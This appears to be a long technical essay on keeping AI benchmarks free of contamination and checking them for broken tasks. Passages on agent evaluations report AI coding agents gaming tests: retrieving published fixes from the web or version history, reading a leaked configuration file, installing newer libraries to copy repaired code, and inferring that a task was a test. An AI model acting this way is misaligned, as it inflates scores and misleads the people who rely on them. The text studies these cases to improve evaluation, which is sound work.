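A program can also remove the clues that let a model use what it already knows. Linguistics olympiads give students a few sentences in an unfamiliar language, with translations, and ask them to work out the grammar. A model that has learned Welsh can skip this work and translate directly. *LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by replacing the letters of the foreign language in 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad.

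The program can't swap letters freely, because some problems depend on relationships between sounds. The Turkish suffix meaning "without" is *-siz* after e or i, *-suz* after o or u, *-süz* after ö or ü, and *-sız* after a or ı. The program can swap whole pairs of vowels with each other, but splitting a pair could make the rule impossible to find. Khouja and colleagues therefore wrote replacement rules by hand for each problem. They also left the names of people and sacred places unchanged, and kept loanwords recognisable where they might help a solver. The program generated up to six disguised versions of each problem, which together with the originals gave 6,995 short questions.

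The best models scored about 59% on the original problems, but none exceeded 48% on the disguised ones. The drops were especially large for some widely spoken languages. Averaged across models, accuracy fell by 59 points on a Japanese problem and 57 on an Italian one. In a separate test, Khouja and colleagues removed the information needed to solve the problems. GPT-4o still answered 8% of the original questions correctly, partly by translating directly, but only 2% of the disguised ones.

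Part of the drop may be due to the strange spelling. Khouja and colleagues gave six of the easier problems to 172 people, who did 5.7 points worse on the disguised versions. Reasoning models did 5.8 points worse on the same problems. The 11-point drop therefore probably overstates how much the best models had relied on knowing the languages, although the result for these six easier problems may not hold for the rest.

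Leaked answers probably don't explain the whole effect. Khouja and colleagues also tested some of the models on five problems from 2025 that had not yet appeared online, so the models had presumably never seen them, though they had seen the languages. Disguising the problems lowered scores by a similar amount. A designer can use such a disguise to separate reasoning from knowledge of a subject, as long as someone first works out which features of the problem it must preserve.

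### Covering many families

BeyondBench has a separate generator for each of its 44 tasks. Of these, 29 are easy tasks such as sorting and arithmetic, five are medium tasks involving number sequences, and ten are hard puzzles such as Sudoku and the Tower of Hanoi. The benchmark's 117 variations all belong to the medium and hard tasks. When a puzzle has several solutions, a solver lists them all and the benchmark accepts any one. The program also avoids puzzles whose solutions are too long for a model's output limit. A Tower of Hanoi with eight discs takes 255 moves, or about 3,000 tokens, while one with twelve discs takes 4,095 moves, or about 49,000 tokens.

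Srivastava and colleagues tested 101 models, using 1,000 instances of each variation for open models and 100 per task for commercial ones. GPT-5 scored 97% on the easy tasks and 72% on the hard ones, and the best open model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 93% and 59%. Without tools such as code execution, GPT-5 scored 50% on the hard tasks. These results are for 2025 models, but the way the scores fell is still informative. Most open models could solve the Tower of Hanoi with three to five discs but failed completely with six or more. Because a generator can add one disc at a time, it can reveal a threshold that a fixed set of puzzles might have missed.

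BeyondBench's main results all use the seed 42, and its code is public, so anyone can reproduce the test and its answers by running the program with that seed and the same settings. Until a tester changes the seed, the benchmark is as exposed to contamination as any other public benchmark.

### Training on the generator

A new seed solves that problem but not a more basic one, because the new instances still come from the same families. A developer who has the generator can produce unlimited practice material and train a model on it without using a test item. *The CLRS-Text Algorithmic Reasoning Language Benchmark* (2024) describes a generator for 30 textbook algorithms that its creators used both to train models and to test them, and developers have trained on huge numbers of generated puzzles that resemble the ARC-AGI tests.

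To measure how much such practice helps, Srivastava and colleagues trained five models on up to 66,000 BeyondBench problems generated from other seeds, then tested them on the usual set. The table shows accuracy before and after training for two of the models.

| Tasks | Qwen2.5-7B before | Qwen2.5-7B after | GPT-OSS-20B before | GPT-OSS-20B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 62% | 89% | 87% | 94% |
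| Medium | 30% | 68% | 63% | 81% |
| Hard | 16% | 29% | 52% | 67% |

They report that training raised Qwen2.5-7B's overall score from 36% to 57%, although the after-training figures in the table average 62%. By either figure, the trained model beat Qwen2.5-72B, which is ten times its size and scored 53% without the training. Training on a fifth of the data produced more than half of the reported gain.

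Srivastava and colleagues reply that learning a general method from similar problems is genuine learning, which their benchmark is meant to measure. They are right that practice on other seeds differs from memorising answers. When they trained the same model on the test questions of MATH, a set of competition problems, its score rose from 52% to 98%. But such a benchmark can't show whether a model worked out the method itself or learned it from thousands of examples.

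A proposal based on the Caesar cipher has the same problem. The cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so "ab" becomes "bc" with a shift of 1. Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, argue that a good benchmark should be easy to renew, keep the same difficulty and give no advantage to a model that has seen it before. They offer the cipher as an example because a program can encode endless new texts. However, there are only 25 shifts, and their own results suggest that exposure does help. In December 2024, GPT-4o decoded ordinary English words correctly every time with a shift of 3, the most common one online, but only 80% of the time with a shift of 6 and 68% with a shift of 9. It encoded 64% of words correctly with a shift of 3 and none with the other two.

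Musawi and Lu doubt that training would fix this, because GPT-4o barely improved after seeing 50 solved examples in its instructions. But they did not train a model on the cipher, and the BeyondBench experiment makes it likely that practice on all 25 shifts would help. GPT-4o also wrote a correct decoding or encoding program every time they asked for one. If they had let it run these programs, the benchmark would have been close to saturated from the start.

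A tester can publish the instances from some seeds and keep a matched set from other seeds private. Comparing a model's scores on the two sets doesn't reveal whether it was trained on the generator's other output, because that training would raise both scores equally.

### Keeping the family new

Benchmark designers can keep the generator private as well as the seeds, so that developers can't run it for practice. But developers can often rebuild it from a few examples, so hiding it helps only if the tasks reveal little about how they were made. Anyone who has read two or three of the scheduling puzzles, for instance, could write a program that produces more.

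Another option is to publish the individual rules but reserve some of their combinations for the test. The scheduling task could have ten optional conditions, such as a late part, a second engineer or a repair that must come before another. Ten conditions give 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, which leaves plenty to reserve. Some combinations may not create a new problem, since adding a lunch break at a fixed hour, for example, may only move all the later times. The designer can run the methods that solve the published versions on each new combination and keep only the tasks where they fail, as sorting by deadline did once a part arrived late.

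*AlgoBench* (2026) applies a similar idea to programming by automatically generating variants of known problems. Each variant needs a different algorithm from the original, or one whose running time grows differently with the size of the input, so a model can't just reuse a solution it remembers. The benchmark contains 598 variants, each with a reference solution and a slow program that checks answers by brute force.

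A third option is to hold back whole families. The designer writes generators for, say, 40 kinds of task, publishes 30 and tests models on the other ten. This comes closest to testing whether a model can handle something new, but it makes the number of families much more important than the number of instances. If a model's accuracy varies between families with a standard deviation of σ, and the test has F families with n instances each, the standard error of its average score is about

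√(σ²/F + s²/(F × n)),

where s is the typical standard deviation of a single right-or-wrong result within a family. With ten families, σ of 25 points and s of 40, the error is 8.0 points with 100 instances per family and 7.9 with 10,000. Forty families of 100 would halve it. The margin of ±0.4 points that BeyondBench reports for GPT-5 describes repeated runs on the same 44 tasks, and says almost nothing about how GPT-5 would do on a forty-fifth.

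People also have to invent the families. GSM-Symbolic began with 100 questions written by people, and LingOly-TOO began with 82 olympiad problems and 82 handmade sets of rules. A held-out family loses its value once developers know about it, because they can write their own generator.

### When a known procedure is the right thing to test

None of this matters much if the purpose is to test whether a model can apply a known procedure reliably. A maintenance company that wants a model to schedule its repairs every morning needs the schedule to be right for any set of deadlines, whether the model invented the method or practised it many times. Fresh instances rule out the possibility that the model has only memorised some answers.

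A generator is especially useful here because it can produce very large samples. To show with 95% confidence that a model makes fewer than one mistake in a thousand, a tester needs the model to solve about 3,000 instances in a row without a mistake. Hardly anyone would pay people to write that many schedules, but a program can produce them almost for free. The settings have to resemble the company's real work, since a model that is reliable with three repairs may fail with twelve. The test should also allow the tools that the company would use, such as running code.

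Testing whether a model can work out a method for itself requires a task family that the developer has not trained it on, not just fresh instances. The first few instances are the most informative, especially if the model can learn from feedback during the test. Procedural generation is also a poor fit for problems whose answers no program can compute, such as deciding which experiment to run next or noticing that an engineer has misdiagnosed a fault. A program can change the details of such a case, but a person may still have to judge every answer.

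## Keeping the tasks secret and the test sealed

A task stays new to a model only while it is absent from the training data and the model cannot look it up during the test. The weakest protections leave the tasks public and rely on developers not to train on them. The strongest keep every readable copy away from the developer, but they cost more and make the benchmark harder for outsiders to check.

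### Tasks that anyone can read

The weakest protection is a canary string, such as the long random string of characters that marks the files of BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks. A developer can remove every document that contains the string before training, and a tester can ask a finished model to produce it. *BetterBench* (2024), an assessment of benchmark quality, recommends canary strings for both purposes.

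Filtering works only if developers do it and everyone who copies the tasks also copies the canary string. Before training Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic dropped documents that contained canary strings, documents with five or more exact question-and-answer pairs from a test, and documents that shared more than 40% of their 20-token runs with a test. Rephrased questions from the AIME contest still got through, along with official solutions and answers written by models. One question asked for the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator. The model's working ended in 27,903/32,768, which gives 60,671, but it wrote the correct answer, 237, which it had probably memorised.

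A model's ability to recite a canary string is only weak evidence that it trained on the tasks. The forum post *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that Gemini 3 reliably produces BIG-bench's string, and infers that Google probably trained on a broad set of benchmark data. But articles about benchmarks also quote the string, so the model may have learned it from them. The result suggests that Google didn't remove every document containing the string.

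A single leaked copy of a task can matter more than its size suggests, because developers often select training text with programs that rate its quality. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of French and English models, found that some of these programs rank benchmark questions very highly. If a developer keeps the top 5% of documents and the leaked task is among them, its share of the training data rises about 20-fold.

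Encryption can keep test data out of training sets even if developers don't run a filter. *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (Jacovi et al., 2023) recommends putting test files in a password-protected archive and publishing the password next to it. People can still read the tasks, but automatic crawlers collect only scrambled text. Compression without a password is not enough, because some crawlers unpack files. The protection fails once somebody posts the unpacked tasks, so the paper also recommends a licence that forbids distributing altered versions. Jacovi et al. assume that developers are honest. A dishonest developer can enter the password, and so can an agent that can browse the web and run code.

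A designer can also publish the questions, keep the answers, and score submissions through a website. This hides the answer key, but a developer can still have people or a strong model answer the questions. A developer can also work out the key from the scores. If the test has 500 questions with four options each and the site reports the exact number correct, a developer can recover the whole key in at most 1,001 submissions by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. The site can prevent this by limiting submissions. The site also costs money to run, and researchers may not use it. For five datasets with such sites, Jacovi and colleagues found an average of 4.2 models per dataset whose developers had cited the dataset but tested on its public development questions instead.

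### Tasks that nobody publishes

A private set keeps the questions secret too. If the model is open, the tester can download it and run the test on their own computers, so the developer never receives the questions. A commercial model normally runs on its developer's servers, and the tester has to send each question there in readable form, which makes the set only semi-private.

Jacovi and colleagues consider a test compromised for all of a company's future models once anyone sends it to the company, unless the company guarantees not to train on it. They advise testers not to test models without such a guarantee. Some developers also agree not to log the questions. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) point out in *Double Blind Evals* that such agreements still require trust and can fail by accident. An engineer investigating a fault might copy some traffic into a file that another team later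 uses for training, and the tester would never find out.

A benchmark that publishes only total scores can still reveal its tasks to whoever runs the model's server. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that operate software by looking at the screen, has a private set for which it releases no screenshots or individual results. Its rules tie every test to fixed versions of the data, code and prompts so that an auditor can establish what was run. But the tests go through the model's server, so the server's operator still receives the inputs.

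A task can also leak through the people who handle it. The person who wrote the cold-store question might reuse it in a course, or a reviewer might paste it into a chatbot to check the arithmetic, which Soohak's contributors promised not to do. The designers might print it as an example in a paper, and Jacovi and colleagues warn that other researchers reuse such examples many times. Anthropic's account of the AIME leak includes the question and its answer. Deleting a task that has become public does not remove the copies on code-sharing sites and in question banks.

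The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who handle the tasks. If 20 people have access and each has a 1% chance of leaking the tasks in a year, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%. With 100 people it is 63%. A designer can reduce the damage by giving each reviewer only part of the set, and by writing separate, unscored examples for publication.

### Sealed machines and single-use tests

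To test a commercial model without showing its developer the questions, a tester could ask for a copy of the model. Developers rarely agree, because the model is valuable and may be dangerous if misused. Trask and colleagues propose instead running the model in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose chip encrypts everything in memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it.

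The chip also produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. The developer and the tester each check that this matches the software they agreed on. Once both have confirmed the match, the developer sends the encrypted model to the enclave and the tester sends the encrypted questions. Each side must approve the other's code before it runs. Either side may hide parts of its code if those parts use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out. The enclave then releases the results and shuts down.

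In a pilot, Trask and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on safety prompts from AILuminate that no model had processed. Staff at AVERI, a non-profit auditor, encrypted the prompts and judged the model's answers. A second test used private prompts from Singapore's AI safety institute. A 2024 trial had used only GPT-2 and five rows of data. The computing overhead is under 5%, and the main obstacle is the time people spend on legal agreements and code review.

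The design assumes that the cloud company and the chip manufacturer won't work together to break the encryption. In the pilot, Google owned the model, ran the cloud and provided the service that verified the signatures. Some of the code was also proprietary, and AVERI accepted that it couldn't inspect all of it. The tester therefore had to trust Google more than the design intends. The pilot ran on a single processor, but the largest models need many connected machines, a setup Trask and colleagues have not yet tried.

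Another way to deal with leaks is to use each task in only one test. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) proposes an event at which developers commit to a fixed version of their model before anyone outside a small committee knows the tasks or even their type. The organisers publish a fingerprint of the encrypted task file so that people can later confirm that nobody changed it. They run every model through the same harness and then release the tasks, code and results.

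The fixed version also stops developers from testing many versions and reporting the best. Cruz and Aji cite a developer that tried 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, before releasing one. If 27 versions are equally good and each score has a standard error of 2 points, the best score will be about 4 points too high on average.

Nobody has yet run the event Cruz and Aji describe. It needs new tasks every time, and with only a few, the ranking may depend on which ones the committee happened to choose. If a commercial model stays on its developer's servers, the organisers can't be sure the developer hasn't changed it or given it extra tools. Cruz and Aji would therefore report such results separately, as less certain than those for models the organisers run themselves.

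### When an agent can look up the answer

A task that never entered the training data is still of little use if the model can find the answer during the test. Wang and colleagues, whose agent looked up answers to medical exam questions, distinguish three degrees of exposure. The agent's search may turn up pages about the benchmark, a page with the question or its source, or a page with both the question and the answer. Gemini Deep Research, a commercial system, visited pages of the last kind for 60 of 100 questions sampled from MedQA, a medical exam benchmark.

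Search also helps in legitimate ways. On MedXpertQA, a harder medical test, Wang and colleagues found that web access raised their main agent's score from 28% to 41%. They detected the answer in its search results for only 23 of 2,450 questions. The gain from search therefore doesn't measure cheating, because most of it may come from ordinary research.

In coding tests built from old bugs, the fix is usually public. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes a mid-2026 experiment by Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools. Claude Opus 4.8, at its maximum effort setting, scored 87.1% on SWE-bench Pro under the usual conditions. Cursor then removed each project's version history, which can include later fixes, and blocked internet access except to sites that supply software packages. The score fell to 73.0%. The 14-point drop combines the effects of both changes,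 so it doesn't show how much came from restricting internet access alone.

Cursor used a model to audit 731 of the original runs. The model judged that Opus had found the repair on the web in 57% of them and in the project's history in 9%. Of the successful runs, 63% had retrieved the repair. Those runs account for about 55 points of the 87.1% score, but the score fell by only 14 points with the restrictions in place. Opus could apparently have solved about three quarters of those tasks without retrieving the repair. The true share may be higher, since the restrictions could also have blocked legitimate help such as documentation.

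The restrictions changed the order of the models on SWE-bench Multilingual, a similar test that covers several programming languages.

| Model | Usual conditions | Restricted | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, fell from second place to last among these four models, and it lost 20.7 points on SWE-bench Pro. Cursor has some interest in the result because it promotes its own private benchmark, but the findings also make its model look worse. The size of the drop also depends on the instructions, since the agents tried to look up answers more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping.

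Leftover details can reveal that a task is a test. In one case that Jain describes, an agent tried to reproduce a bug from 2019, but the copy of the program on the test machine dated from after the repair, so the bug didn't appear. The agent inferred that somebody had already solved the problem and began looking for the solution. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that agents had discovered one solution in a configuration file that the testers had accidentally left in the environment, which blocking the internet would not have prevented.

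CAISI now runs coding tests entirely offline, according to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. For hacking tests, it allows software installation and access to a short list of websites. A designer should also remove project histories and leftover files. Cursor deletes the history before the agent starts and restores it only for scoring. CAISI saw an agent install a newer version of a library and read the repaired code there, so a designer who allows installation should restrict package versions as well as websites.

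Some tests can't run offline because they measure research skills. Anthropic blocked a list of websites when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Humanity's Last Exam, but a blocklist misses any copy of the test that its creators don't know about. BrowseComp-Plus, a version of the BrowseComp research test, instead gives models a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents that people have checked. The designer can search this collection for leaked answers beforehand, but the test no longer measures how well a model copes with the open web.

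Testers also need to read transcripts of the runs, which are often too long and numerous for people to review alone. CAISI has several models read each transcript, given the intended solution and examples of what does and does not count as cheating. People then check the suspicious cases. CAISI started with models that flagged too much, because a false alarm is easier to correct than a missed case. Automatic review still misses some cases. On one of Wang and colleagues' medical sets, their detector found 83% of the leaked answers that people had identified.

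Test designers have to tell agents what is allowed. CAISI once forbade agents in a hacking test to look up any information about a weakness, although a human researcher would normally examine the program's source code. Its new rule allows agents to look at the source code but not at published analyses of the weakness. CAISI recommends failing any run that breaks the rules, since an agent could otherwise gain points by ignoring them.

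### Questions that a model can answer but not learn from

*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, a position paper from May 2026, proposes publicly releasing benchmarks in a form that models could answer but not train on. The proposal relies on the fact that training requires the text itself, because a model learns to predict each token from the tokens before it. To answer a question, a model first processes the question and stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every token at each layer. It can then write its answer from these numbers without using the text again.

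To release the cold-store question in this form, a designer would run it through a widely used "anchor" model and publish the resulting keys and values. The designer would also publish the last token's numbers from the next-to-last layer, which the model needs to begin its answer, and the reference solution in plain text. A crawler would collect a large table of numbers and the time 08:10, but not the question.

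The release must be impractical to turn back into text, produce about the same answers as the original question, and be convertible for other models, because each model stores different numbers. Conversion is the least developed of these. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* draws on experiments in which researchers joined layers from different networks with little loss, but it doesn't test conversion on a benchmark. Conversion errors could lower some models' scores more than others'. The method also doesn't suit agent tasks, where the input depends on what the model does. For a small Llama 2 model, 100,000 tokens of questions would take up about 50 gigabytes, or perhaps 350 megabytes after heavy compression.

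A developer who ignored the designer's wishes could probably defeat the scheme. Researchers have recovered text from stored keys and values, although their methods work much less well on many newer models. Anyone with the anchor model might also be able to recover the question more simply, by loading the stored keys and values and asking the model to repeat it. If the model has enough information to answer the question, it can probably restate it. A developer could also write a training program that keeps the stored keys and values fixed and adjusts the model until it gives the published answers.

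The proposal claims protection only against standard training methods, and suggests adding noise to the numbers or withholding the anchor model where stronger protection is needed. For now, it would mainly prevent accidental training, which a password-protected archive already does with far less effort. Its advantage is that testers never need to unpack the questions, so fewer readable copies exist.

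### What secrecy costs

When a test is private, outsiders can't correct errors in its questions. On the original GSM8K, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B made the same number of errors. Cruz and Aji report that after other researchers cleaned up the questions, Llama made eight times as many errors as Claude. The researchers could do this because GSM8K is public. FrontierMath had been in use for about 18 months before Epoch AI announced the errors in its private problems. Secrecy also doesn't keep a test difficult, since private sets saturate about as fast as public ones.

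Secrecy also gives more power to whoever holds the tasks. The holder decides which models to test and how often, and may share the tasks with a sponsor, as happened with FrontierMath. Outsiders may not know the test conditions. CAISI learned from other testers' published transcripts that they had run SWE-bench Verified without internet access, while CAISI had allowed it. Public transcripts also let outsiders work out how strongly access to project histories had affected the SWE-bench rankings.

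An independent auditor can read the tasks under a confidentiality agreement, check the answers and confirm the test conditions. This is probably the best option for safety tests that could be dangerous to publish. But the public then has to trust the auditor, and one more person could leak the tasks. An auditor paid by the benchmark's owner may also be reluctant to report serious faults. A published fingerprint of the task file proves only that the tasks haven't changed, so it can't replace an audit.

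Another option is to publish part of the set. If a designer releases 50 of 500 tasks, chosen at random, and outsiders find five faulty ones, the best estimate of the fault rate for the whole set is 10%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 22%. If they find no faults, the rate could still be around 6%. The sample has to be random because tasks picked as good examples are poor evidence about the rest. The designer must also stop scoring models on the released tasks, which developers can use to practise the format.

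Designers can publish the whole task set after its last use, which lets outsiders check all of it without exposing a test that is still running. Any corrections will come too late for people who have already relied on the scores, but if the designers have kept the models' answers, outsiders can rescore them with a corrected key.

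## How to check that a new task is fair and correctly scored

A new task is more likely to contain a mistake than one that people have used for years, because often only its author has tried to solve it. Users of a benchmark gradually find and report its errors. A designer who keeps replacing tasks loses that help and has to look for errors before each release.

### Why authors miss their own mistakes

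Suppose a refrigeration engineer wrote the cold-store question and knows that cold-store alarms read the temperature only every quarter hour. The store reaches −12 °C at 08:10, so the engineer's answer is 08:15. The question doesn't mention this, so anyone who reasons correctly from the text will answer 08:10 and get no credit. The engineer can reread the question many times without noticing the omission, because the missing fact seems too obvious to write down.

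Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, blame many faults on the "curse of knowledge" and on task writers' tendency to treat their own solution as the only one. In their example from BIXBench, a set of bioinformatics tasks, a question asks for all genes whose activity differs significantly between two groups. The reference program first drops two samples that the question never mentions, and experts who re-reviewed the task did not object.

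Even careful review leaves many faults, as Epoch AI found with FrontierMath. Before its release, people and models also reviewed Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) still found faults in 28 tasks. In 16, the instructions didn't match the tests. Twelve had stopped working properly after release because a website or software package had changed, so old tasks need checking too.

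### Checking a task before release

The best check is to have at least two people who know the subject solve the task without the answer key, using only what the model will get. If both answer 08:10 but the key has 08:15, the designer can ask the task's author how they got 08:15. If the solvers disagree, the wording may be ambiguous. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says two experts should also independently reach the same verdict on whether an answer passes. People play-test ARC-AGI-3's games for similar reasons.

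The designer should then run the reference solution through the same scoring program used for the models, with the same time and memory limits. If it passes, the task has at least one solution that the scorer accepts. Running a second reference solution, written by someone who has not seen the first, shows whether the scorer also accepts a different approach. Buchanan and colleagues allow at least 1.5 times the resources that the reference solution and its tests need. Rerunning the reference solution every few months can reveal that an outside change has broken the task.

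Scorers often reject correct answers because of their form. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published research, partly because the scorer marked "96.12" wrong when the reference answer was "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after Anthropic fixed this and other faults and used a less restrictive harness. Anthropic also describes METR tasks that told agents to reach a certain score, while the scorer required them to exceed it, so models that followed the instructions did worse than models that ignored them.

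A scorer must also reject bad work. The easiest test is to submit nothing, which should score zero, and then random answers, which should score no better than guessing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent returning empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, while one based on GPT-4o passed 35%. Some of those tasks ask for something impossible, such as changing a ticket that the rules don't allow to be changed, and the scorer checks that the agent changed nothing, so an empty response passes. The paper also reports that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a test of freelance programming, without completing any of the work.

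Finally, the designer should run several models on the tasks and read what they did. Anthropic advises that a task is usually broken if a strong model fails it in all of 100 attempts. But a task that every model fails may just be hard, so someone has to read the attempts and decide whether the failures were fair. Zhu and colleagues also suggest checking models that fail easy tasks but pass hard ones, since they may have found a shortcut. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) attributes only seven recorded failures, or 4.7%, to broken tasks, some of which relied on search engines that no longer worked. It recommends that designers also report how often their scorer rejects correct work.

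### OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks

In 2024, OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified by having three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and keeping 500. In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to faults in the tasks. It chose 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

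The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). OpenAI had picked tasks that o3 often failed, so this rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks are about 16% of the benchmark's 500.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, which Scale AI had built in much the same way, from changes to real software projects. On its 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of these tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks based on their instructions, their tests and models' attempts at them. AI agents then examined each flagged task several times, running the tests and reading the project's code, before a researcher made the final decision. The audit classed 200 tasks (27.4%) as broken.

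Five engineers also reviewed each of the 286 tasks and together identified 249 as broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. They formed their own opinions before reading the agents' analysis but could use it afterwards, so the two results are not fully independent. The engineers did not review the other 445 tasks, which may contain faults that the filter missed. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

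It sorted the faults into four types. *Overly strict tests* reject correct work because it differs from the original fix in an unimportant way. In a SWE-bench Verified task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The task description never mentions that name, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails immediately.

*Underspecified prompts* leave out something the tests require. One task from SymPy, a mathematics library, came from a code change that fixed three bugs. The prompt describes only one of them, but the tests check all three, so models often fixed the described bug and still failed.

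*Low-coverage tests* check too little of what a task requires. The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, whose author audited 100 random tasks with Claude's help, describes a task from the discussion software NodeBB. The model has to change the code so that people can register with only an invitation and no email address. Both tests supply an email address, so they never check the new feature.

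*Misleading prompts* lead the model toward a wrong solution or contradict the tests. Tu and colleagues found a clear case in another benchmark, ScienceAgentBench, where the instructions name one data file and the reference solution uses a different one. A SWE-Bench Pro task from a program called Flipt has a related fault, but in the tests. An operator should return "true" when a value is *not* in a list. The original programmers made it do the opposite, and the tests contain the same mistake, so a model that writes the operator correctly fails.

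These faults are common in tasks built from software projects because programmers write tests to check their own change, often after a long discussion that the model never sees. SWE-Bench Pro adds a list of requirements to each task to make up for this. According to the forum post, these lists often go far beyond what the tests check.

### The highest honest score

Suppose 30% of a benchmark's tasks are broken so that correct work always fails. The highest score a model can get honestly is then 70%. A model that scores 80% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. If it solved only 90% of the sound tasks, those gave it 63 points, so it must have passed more than half of the broken tasks to get the other 17.

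A score above the honest limit suggests that the model had information that the task didn't provide. It may have learned a hidden requirement in training, as GPT-5.2 apparently did with the `edit_only` parameter, or found the original fix during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. A high score can also be innocent, since a model can sometimes guess a missing name from the style of the surrounding code.

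The highest score a model can reach honestly on SWE-Bench Pro is above 70%, because some of the broken tasks accept incomplete work rather than reject correct work. The engineers judged 34.1% of all tasks broken and chose low coverage as the main fault in 9.4%. That leaves 24.7% that may reject correct work, for a limit of about 75%. The agents' figures, 27.4% broken and 4.1% with low coverage, give a limit of about 77%. A forum commenter who audited the whole set judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, which would put the limit between 76% and 85%. The top score of 80.3% is therefore suspicious but possible to reach honestly.

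Claude Opus 4.8's results in Cursor's experiment are consistent with this. It scored above all of these limits under the usual conditions and below them once Cursor restricted its access.

Tasks that pass incomplete work also make scores below the limit harder to interpret. Suppose every model fails 25% of the tasks and passes 9%, and the other 66% are sound. A model that can do 80% of this kind of work will score about 62%, and one that can do 60% will score about 49%. The faulty tasks reduce the 20-point difference to 13 points, and 9 points of each score are not evidence of ability.

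If the 82 faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified are all truly impossible, the highest possible score is about 84%, which may partly explain why progress slowed near 81%. But OpenAI audited only tasks that a model often failed, so it could easily have missed tests that are too lenient. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, looked at successful solutions instead. They had models write extra tests for code that the existing tests never ran. Then they had a model write subtly wrong solutions that still passed, along with tests to catch them. Three models voted on whether each altered solution was really wrong, and a model loosened any test that rejected a correct solution.

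The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 solutions that had passed before, or about 20%. The leading agent fell from first place to fifth, and its score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%. The 20% figure depends on many judgments about which solutions are wrong. In one Django task, for example, 25 solutions had passed even though they would fail if a database password were stored as a number instead of text. Yu and colleagues count these as wrong because the function that receives the password accepts only text. A reviewer could object that the request, as they summarise it, doesn't mention numeric passwords, so the new test might itself check an unstated requirement.

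A project might reject a solution even if it passes good tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the solutions that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. The agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human programmer would, so METR does not treat the result as a basic limit on their ability. The result is still a reason for designers to have experts read some passing solutions as well as failing ones.

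### Using models as checkers

Models now make it affordable to check every task. Tu and colleagues built BenchGuard, which gives a model a task's instructions, reference solution, scoring program and computer set-up and has it look for contradictions between them. Auditing 50 BIXBench tasks with five models cost under $15, and all five detected the two missing samples that the experts had overlooked. On ScienceAgentBench, BenchGuard found 12 faults that the benchmark's developers later confirmed, even though nine specialists had helped review the tasks before release.

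In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) ran a similar tool, Auto Benchmark Audit, on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It reported major faults in 25.7% of the tasks, ranging from 13% of mathematics tasks to 42% of safety tasks. When people checked 56 of these reports, they fully agreed with 73% and at least partly agreed with 91%. The true rate may be somewhat lower than 25.7%, unless the tool missed as many faults as it wrongly reported.

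The table compares these checkers with faults that people had identified or repaired. It counts only exact matches.

| Benchmark | Checker | Share of known faults found | Share of reports that matched a known fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Buchanan's audit workflow | 71.4% | 57.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Auto Benchmark Audit | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| BIXBench | Auto Benchmark Audit | 62.5% | 50.0% |
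| BIXBench | BenchGuard, best single model | 54.2% | 38.7% |
| BIXBench | BenchGuard, five models together | 83.3% | not given |

A report that matches no known fault could still be correct, because the human reviewers may have missed the fault. They also sometimes corrected things that were fine. In one BIXBench task, for example, experts added a rule about the answer's format, although the scorer already accepted either format.

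Buchanan and colleagues' percentages imply that their workflow flagged 35 of the 89 tasks, including 20 of the 28 that needed repair. The other eight were among the 54 tasks it passed, so about 15% of those were faulty. These figures may overstate the workflow's accuracy because it helped choose the repairs. A designer who has people review only the flagged tasks will miss such faults, so people should also review a random sample of the rest.

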